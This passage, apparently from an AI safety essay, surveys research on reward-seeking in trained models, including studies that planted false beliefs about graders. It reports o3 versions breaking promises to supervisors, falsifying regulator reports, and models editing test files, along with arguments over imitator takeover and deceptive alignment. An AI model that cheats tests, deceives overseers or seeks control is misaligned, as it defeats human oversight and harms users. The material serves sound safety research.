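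OpenAI has studied this kind of reasoning in its own models, and Højmark and colleagues report that it became more common during the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to disregard the user. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, and a model's written reasoning does not always match what it does, so they wanted a test based on behaviour.

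### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants to help its users and a model that wants a high score behave the same way as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues separated them by giving models false beliefs:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a fictional world. In this world OpenAI's grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another.
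2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model they are testing on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Both copies carry out the same programming tasks.
4. The researchers subtract the second copy's rate of using a style from the first copy's.

Let R be the share of programs written in style A. The gap is

R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A).

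A positive gap means that the model tends to choose the style the grader prefers. The styles are matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents never show an AI following anyone's preference, so the copies have no examples of this to imitate.

The researchers swapped the preferences because a simpler test had failed. When the documents gave only one party's preference, models assumed that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership would support EU law, so it adopted the style.

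To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

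They then tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested whether the model would be dishonest to finish a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

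| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model honest most of the time, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. The two versions differed in the same way on a second task, which gave them a reason to falsify reports to a regulator.

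### When the model already cheats

Reward hacking is narrower than reward-seeking. It means getting a high score by a trick, such as editing the tests that are supposed to check a program. A model could learn one trick without caring about graders in general. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they edited the test files. On one feature of programming style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b after this training, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had probably learned more than a single trick.

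IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models can learn to exploit loopholes in their training tasks even when the scoring rule is correct. The models could apply these exploits to new tasks, and researchers could teach the exploits to other models. An exploit learned through reinforcement learning in one round of training could therefore reach later rounds through ordinary imitation.

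Reward hacking can also lead to wider misbehaviour, much as training on insecure code does. According to Højmark and colleagues, inoculation prompting partly prevents this because it makes the rewarded behaviour more consistent with the instructions, but undesirable behaviour can still carry over to other situations.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. Olmo's training may have differed in some way that matters. The test may also have missed reward-seeking that was present, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively to get reliable results and warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model is hard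 to interpret. The evidence so far supports the claim that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

### How a rare habit spreads

Researchers have begun to work out which traits reinforcement learning makes more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour before this stage helps to predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a trait can change dramatically. Predictions improved when the researchers also considered how well the trait scored. In the training method they used, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours the attempts that beat the average. If a trait appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage of Ā, each batch strengthens the trait in proportion to

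π × Ā.

A trait that appears in one attempt in a thousand with an advantage of 2 gets a push of 0.002, while one that appears in one attempt in five with an advantage of 0.5 gets a push of 0.1, which is fifty times as large. Rare traits therefore spread slowly at first and faster as they become more common. A trait that never appears gets no direct push.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) used a related calculation, which combines how closely a trait correlates with reward before training and how easily training can change it. In all three settings tested, the calculation correctly predicted whether answers would at first get longer or shorter. Length is much easier to measure than a motive, so this is only a first step toward predicting motives.

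*Physics of RL*, a post with a simple mathematical model, applies the same kind of reasoning to reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* divides attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about its reward and those in which it does not. If p is the share of the first kind, the expected reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where s is the average reward for attempts that involve such reasoning and l is the average for the rest. Reward-seeking grows while s is greater than l. If thinking about the grader succeeds 80% of the time and ordinary work succeeds 50% of the time, p rises. But the model is also improving at ordinary work, and if l reaches 80% while p is still small, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it has spread.

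More varied training can favour reward-seeking. Practice at checking receipts does little for writing summaries, whereas practice at guessing what a grader wants may help with both. Under these assumptions, each additional kind of task gives reward-seeking more practice than it gives any single ordinary skill. Reward-seeking therefore prevails above a critical number of tasks, which is higher if the model rarely thought about rewards at the start. The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including the clean division of attempts into two kinds. A commenter added that the analysis leaves out the burden of learning many separate skills, which might favour reward-seeking even more.

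Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, replaces this sketch with a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. If *Physics of RL* is right about varied training, engineers who add more kinds of task to remove unwanted behaviour could encourage reward-seeking instead. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward also gets full marks on the new tasks, so training does not penalise it.

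Whether reinforcement learning amplifies reward-seeking or introduces it depends on what the trained model is compared with. A model that has read about students cramming for exams and employees flattering their managers may occasionally reason the same way before reinforcement learning begins, and training then amplifies the habit. The habit is still new compared with Hugh's own reasoning if he supplied the records and never thought about how anyone would score his answers.

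Such a model's motive is also unclear. It may want approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues' test cannot distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possibilities, such as a model that wants reinforcement for each individual action, or one that wants people to deploy it regardless of its score. These models might all behave alike during training but differently afterwards.

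In repeated distillation, H grades each new model with help from the previous one. When he rates a new model's advice about his car, for example, he relies on the previous model to estimate the cost of the repair. If the previous model has learned to say what he is inclined to approve, its estimate will support his existing opinion, and he will give high ratings to new models that share it. Careful checking by H, or by someone who does not use the previous model, could keep this bias from being passed on. Checking would not determine what a model does when it believes nobody will grade its answer, because then it has no approval to pursue.

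## Questions no human ever answered

Some of the questions an imitator receives have no counterpart in the records, so nobody can compare how often it deviates on them with how often Hugh does. If there is an answer Hugh would have given, the engineers can still ask whether the imitator's answer matches it. Whether there is one depends on why Hugh never answered the question.

### Would Hugh have an answer?

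Nobody asked Hugh whether his neighbour's van needs winter tyres, but he could easily have answered. There is a fact about what he would say, or at least about how likely each reply is, since his answer might depend on the time of day. Anyone who doubts the model's answer can check it by asking him.

Other questions arise only deep in a tree of models. Suppose one model wrongly reports that a clutch costs £9,000, a second asks how to finance the repair, and a third has to answer "Which lender accepts a clutch as security?" If Hugh saw this question and the messages that led to it, he would probably reply that the price must be wrong. A model trained only on sensible questions might name a lender. HCHᴾ requires only that there be a fact about how Hugh would reply to these messages, and there is one. But his answer in exact HCH is undefined, because exact copies would probably never have asked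 the question. As errors compound, more of a tree's questions may be like this.

Some questions are too long for Hugh to read in a day. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a report of a billion words would take him about 23 years. If he had only a day, he would give up, and so would a faithful imitator. Engineers who want a better answer have to decide how to extend his abilities, for example with summaries written by copies of him or with 23 extra years. The summaries might lead him to one conclusion and the full text to another, and nothing about Hugh today determines which conclusion counts as his.

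He can read an adversarial question of the kind Udell described, but it would change what he wants. He would still write an answer, but as someone the engineers would not have chosen. They can't safely check the model's answer by asking him, because reading the question would cause that change.

### Two explanations for 10,000 records

Even when there is a clear fact about what Hugh would do, the records may not reveal it. Consider two hypotheses:

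- H always does the task.
- H does the task except when the stakes are very high.

Suppose the engineers have 10,000 records, and one question in 100,000 has very high stakes. The chance that the records contain no such question is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90.

In that case both hypotheses fit every record equally well, so the learner's odds between them stay at their starting value, called the prior odds. Many learning methods favour simple explanations. One way to do this is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra yes-or-no choice needed to describe it. If describing the exception takes ten such choices, the hypothesis that includes it starts out 1,024 times less likely than the plain rule. The learner then assigns a 99.9% probability to H always doing the task, whatever H would really do.

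If H does make the exception, the model has failed to reproduce a deviation. A model could also add a deviation that H would not make. A language model trained on many accounts of people who dropped everything in an emergency may initially give the exception a probability of about one half. If H would have carried on with the task, a model that sampled its answers would wrongly deviate in about half of the high-stakes cases.

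A million later queries would contain about ten of these cases. At the same rate, Christiano's tree of 1.1 billion copies would contain about 11,000.

A single relevant record would change the odds greatly. Suppose H abandons one ordinary question in a thousand through carelessness, and the records include a high-stakes one that he abandoned. Such a record is about 1,000 times as likely if he makes the exception as if he doesn't, so odds of 1,024 to 1 against the exception become roughly even. A second such record would make the exception about 1,000 times as likely as the plain rule.

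The engineers could therefore stage high-stakes questions for H. But H may realise that nothing depends on his answer and calmly do the task, and the model would then learn from the records that he always does. Realistic staging would help, though it might require deceiving him.

The prior can also fill a gap with something much worse than a missing exception, such as the hostility of the models trained on insecure code.

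### A planner without the human's limits

David Krueger argued that a preference for simple explanations might itself produce a dangerous imitator. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019), he reasoned as follows:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations and learns to imitate human decisions should end up with something close to the process behind them, which includes planning.
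2. It will probably not learn exactly the right process.
3. It may therefore contain a planner whose aims differ from the human's, and which pursues power or resources because they are useful for almost any aim.

In Krueger's example, the human plans a limited number of steps ahead, and the model learns the same kind of planning without the limit. Limits take extra words to describe, so "find the cheapest way to run a car" is shorter than "find the cheapest way to run a car over three years, compare at most five cars, and stop at dinner time". If Hugh found the best answer before dinner in every recorded case, both descriptions fit the records. On a harder question, Hugh would stop at dinner time, while a model that learned the shorter description would continue and might consider options that he would never think of or would reject.

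Krueger later explained that he was worried about planning better than any human's, since he thought most reasonable priors would treat it as simpler than human planning. He was unsure how much this mattered, writing that the model's mistakes might be fairly harmless and that engineers could try to exclude models that plan. He also noted that the human may know things the model does not, in which case the model could arrive at a very different process.

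### Why a good imitator would not take over

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to Krueger's argument and five others that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They begin by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they had it. A model that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, so a claim that good imitators will do this needs a careful defence at every step.

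They restate Krueger's argument like this:

1. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. At some point, the simplest description of some recorded human actions will be that they achieve X optimally.
3. When the model has to act in a similar situation, it will pursue X optimally instead of as a human would.
4. The optimal way to achieve X usually involves taking control of humanity and using all available resources.

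Cohen and Hutter reject steps 2 and 3. If acting optimally means taking over the world to be sure of success, no recorded action fits that description. Spending hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from seizing power to guarantee that the paper is good. They think the argument confuses two ideas of competence, total control and the ordinary careful work that resembles what was recorded.

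Step 3 would fail even if every recorded action in some situations were optimal. The model has to fit all its records together, and "a human chose these actions" is a simpler explanation than "a human chose most of them, but in situations A, B and C an optimal planner pursued X, Y and Z". Engineers could not make step 3 succeed by accidentally collecting only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognise which actions are optimal.

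I find this reply convincing against a planner that would try to take over the world at every opportunity. Each of Hugh's 10,000 records is evidence against such a planner, because Hugh never tried to take over the world in any of them. The reply is weaker against a planner that looks four years ahead when Hugh looks three. Only questions where the fourth year changes the answer can distinguish the two, and the records may contain none. A commenter who had made a similar reply to Krueger years earlier conceded that human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal could remain a plausible hypothesis after many observations.

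Krueger called that reply "a very good argument" but was not fully persuaded. He pictured a neural network that learns through sudden insights. It might discover planning in general before it learns a person's limits and habits, and it could be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter consider a related worry, that a messy learning system might settle on an explanation that is only close to the right one. They answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, and that an advanced algorithm will probably make any small change that improves the fit. Their answer applies only to differences that show up in the data.

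Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, which is close to Hubinger's worry about a model that behaves like Bob only during training. In deceptive alignment, part of the model has its own goal. It imitates well during training so that training won't change it, and pursues its goal later. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, training rewards the model only for predicting human actions, so no part of it needs beliefs about a world that continues after the current prediction. Second, while the scheming part waits, it only approves the output of the part that imitates the human. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should put the scheming part's parameters to better use. They are less sure of the second reason because it depends on how the network is built.

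Their conclusion covers only total control and extinction, so it doesn't rule out smaller deviations. People skip receipts, recommend transit stops near their homes and rob banks, so a good imitator might do any of these. The observation about human history applies most directly to a model of one person. A tree of a billion models could do things no person ever could, and there are no records of how people behave with that much power.

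Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a real threat. If engineers later train an imitator with rewards, the conclusion may therefore no longer apply to it.

### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator doesn't have to rely on its prior when it can query the human. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps learning while it works and requests help when its leading hypotheses disagree. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the task restarts after each attempt. The paper's results also cover tasks that never restart, where the imitator can't undo a mistake by starting over.

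The imitator chooses each action in four steps:

1. It gives every hypothesis about the human a weight, based on its prior and on what the human has done so far.
2. It keeps a hypothesis in its leading group if the weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all the likelier ones. The engineers choose α, a small positive number.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the group assigns.
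4. It acts with these lowest probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to let the human choose.

The chance of asking is therefore

q = 1 − (the sum, over all actions, of the lowest probability in the group).

Take the two hypotheses about H, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a careless choice in either direction. On an ordinary question, both assign 0.999 to doing the task and 0.001 to abandoning it, so q is 0 and the imitator acts alone. On a high-stakes question, the second hypothesis reverses these numbers. The lowest probability is then 0.001 for each action, and

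q = 1 − (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.998.

The imitator will almost certainly ask H, although it has never seen him face such a question, provided α is small enough. The exception has a weight of about 0.001, so it stays in the leading group if α = 0.0001. If α = 0.01, the exception drops out and the imitator answers without asking H.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agency. An employee picks restaurants for three clients by making four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She makes each choice at random with odds that suit the client, and clients leave if they see strong evidence that the odds are wrong. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about her odds. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her for help an average of 487 times per run, or with roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

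After 1,000 steps of one run, the probability of one combination of choices ranged from 11% to 44% across the hypotheses in the leading group. The imitator used the lowest value, 11%, which left a larger share of decisions to the employee.

The main guarantees depend on the true hypothesis staying in the leading group. If w is the weight it starts with, the chance that it always stays there is at least

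1 − α/w.

With w at one in a million and α at one in a billion, this is 99.9%. While the true hypothesis is in the group, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the human would be, because it always uses the lowest estimate. So it never does anything the human would never do. Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit on how likely any other event can become, based on its probability with the human in charge. This limit tightens very slowly as that probability falls, so it gives much less protection against things H would do occasionally.

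The imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop entirely. If A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of q³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

This limit is finite but can be enormous. The travel agency had 17 possible actions, counting doing nothing, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the limit was about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the imitator needed fewer than 500 requests. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest recording many of the human's actions first, which would usually give the true hypothesis a larger starting weight.

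The guarantees also depend on several assumptions. The true hypothesis must be on the list, and Cohen and colleagues accept that in many real cases it won't be, because a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. The engineers must choose α without knowing w. The limit on unlikely events also requires that neither the human nor the surroundings react to whether the imitator or the human chose an earlier action.

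Hugh might break this last assumption. A strange question is one of hundreds if he works all day, but if he knows that the system calls him only when its hypotheses disagree, he may take a call as a sign that something important is happening and be more willing to abandon the task. The method would then accurately record how Hugh behaves when he is on call, which may differ from how he behaves during a normal workday.

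An older proposal, *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, also asks the human whenever several predictors disagree. A bad predictor can't choose which questions the system asks, so it has to wait for a useful one to come up naturally, and natural questions are unlikely to be harmful if the rest of the system works well. The proposal acknowledges that the predictors might disagree when there is no time to wait for a person. In a large tree, they may also disagree about an adversarial question, and asking Hugh would then expose him to it.

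### Random checks on live questions

Christiano suggested choosing at random which questions a human answers. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, a system that needs a human's judgement consults the human with a small probability, such as 0.001%. In every case it predicts what the human would eventually say if consulted, and acts on that prediction. The human's reply can arrive long afterwards, so a large group could take the human's place, and Christiano mentions a democracy as an example.

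*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains how Christiano's scheme improves on ordinary training. Engineers usually collect training data first and use the model later, when the questions may have changed. Under Christiano's scheme, the training questions are a random sample of those the system faces in use, and the system decides how to respond before anyone picks the sample. If it can't predict which questions the human will check, it can't behave well only on those. Christiano concludes that a learner that behaves well on the training questions must also behave well on the rest. He expected less demanding measures to suffice in most practical cases, but wanted to know whether a robust solution existed for extreme ones.

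The scheme would help with questions that come up only in a tree of models, because the sample would include them. If strange questions about clutches became common, some would reach Hugh, and the next model could learn from his replies.

It helps much less when the bad cases are rare. Suppose a million queries contain ten with very high stakes, and the model does the wrong thing in all ten. With a checking rate of 0.001%, Hugh sees about ten queries, and the chance that any of them is a high-stakes one is about 1 in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, he would have to check a fraction p of all queries, where

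1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.95.

This gives p ≈ 0.26, or about 260,000 checks. The imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree could reach the same ten cases with about ten requests, if the exception is among its leading hypotheses.

This doesn't contradict Christiano's guarantee, because a model that fails on ten queries in a million behaves well on almost all of them. The guarantee limits how often the model fails, but a single failure with very high stakes may matter more than 999,990 good answers. Even when the coin chooses such a case, Hugh's reply may come after the system has acted, too late to undo that decision, though it can still improve later ones.

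Engineers could check important questions more often if they had a reliable way to recognise them, but a model would not flag a question whose importance it failed to detect. Checking when hypotheses disagree therefore works well alongside random checks, which can reveal a kind of question that all the hypotheses get wrong.

### Questions that take months to answer

All these methods treat Hugh as a fixed source of answers, but he could answer some questions only after months of study, and by then he might think differently about the task. Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth, who both work on AI safety, debated in 2025 whether an imitator could capture this kind of change. Wyeth had proposed a way for a person to take advice from a slightly smarter AI, and his plan relied partly on imitation being safe.

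Byrnes agreed that imitation could capture a snapshot of a person, but doubted that it could capture how someone works out new things over weeks and months. He therefore thought replacing people with imitators would lose much of their ability. Wyeth answered that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. He agreed that existing methods didn't imitate people faithfully enough for his plan.

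Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Engineers would train it to a rating of 2500 and stop. They would then train a different network on the record of AlphaZero's improvement from 0 to 2500, and run that network with its weights fixed to see whether it could continue improving to 3500. Byrnes and Wyeth both expected the second network to fail. But Wyeth thought a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero, and Byrnes did not.

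Another commenter argued that a language model could do much of what AlphaZero does by writing text. It would write out a board with an estimated value for each point, explore the most promising moves and the replies to them, and correct its estimates. Byrnes didn't particularly object, but said he was arguing that something must update the model's weights as it learns.

The method that updates the weights also matters for safety. Byrnes said that if engineers add a separate learning method, the result is no longer a pure imitator, and arguments for the safety of imitation may not apply to it. He imagined a model that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind once it trains itself to get a higher score. Wyeth replied that he wanted a system whose only objective is still to imitate people, including the way they learn.

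Byrnes developed his argument in March 2026 in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He accepted that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could discover another system's learning method and run it. But a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has to imitate changes in a learner's weights while its own weights stay fixed. Byrnes thought it might imitate a few steps of learning but not millions. In his example, a language model can imitate Joe as he is today. It can also imitate him after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because its training data covers the subject. But it can't imitate the process that changed Joe well enough to follow him through years of building a completely new field.

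Commenters disagreed in several ways:

- A model can write notes to itself and read them later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass through the network.
- The limit may come from the transformer and not from imitation. A network that carries information forward in another way might do better.
- One commenter trained a small network of a different type to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several options pays best. It had seen only 50 steps of learning in training but continued successfully to the 100th.

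The last result is a tiny but real example of what Byrnes considered impractical on a large scale. He replied to the point about notes with a thought experiment in which engineers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then give the model textbooks on the subject. He predicted that the model could not build on the textbooks, however many notes it wrote, because it would fail to understand the notes in the same way each time it read them. The commenter thought a model might learn to write explanations suited to itself. Byrnes said nobody had run the experiment.

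Wyeth also replied in 2026 that he saw no reason in principle why a system could not use imitation to find the learning method that best matches a person, and then run it. Byrnes asked why anyone would then need the rest of Wyeth's plan, since a million fast copies of Joe could do the work. Wyeth answered that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what the right answer would be, since nobody has lived that long.

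If Byrnes is right, a model of Hugh that receives a question requiring months of study will answer as Hugh would before the study, or with knowledge from elsewhere in its training data. If the study would have convinced Hugh that publishing the answer was dangerous, the model might still publish it, because it never went through that change.

A tree in which every copy works for one day doesn't require anyone to imitate 1,000 years of one life, but each new copy would have to learn from notes what earlier copies discovered. Byrnes pointed out that if a woman who had mastered linear algebra sent her notes back to her earlier self, who would still need weeks to understand them, the notes would not help much. Even an exact copy of Hugh would have the same trouble if he had only a day.
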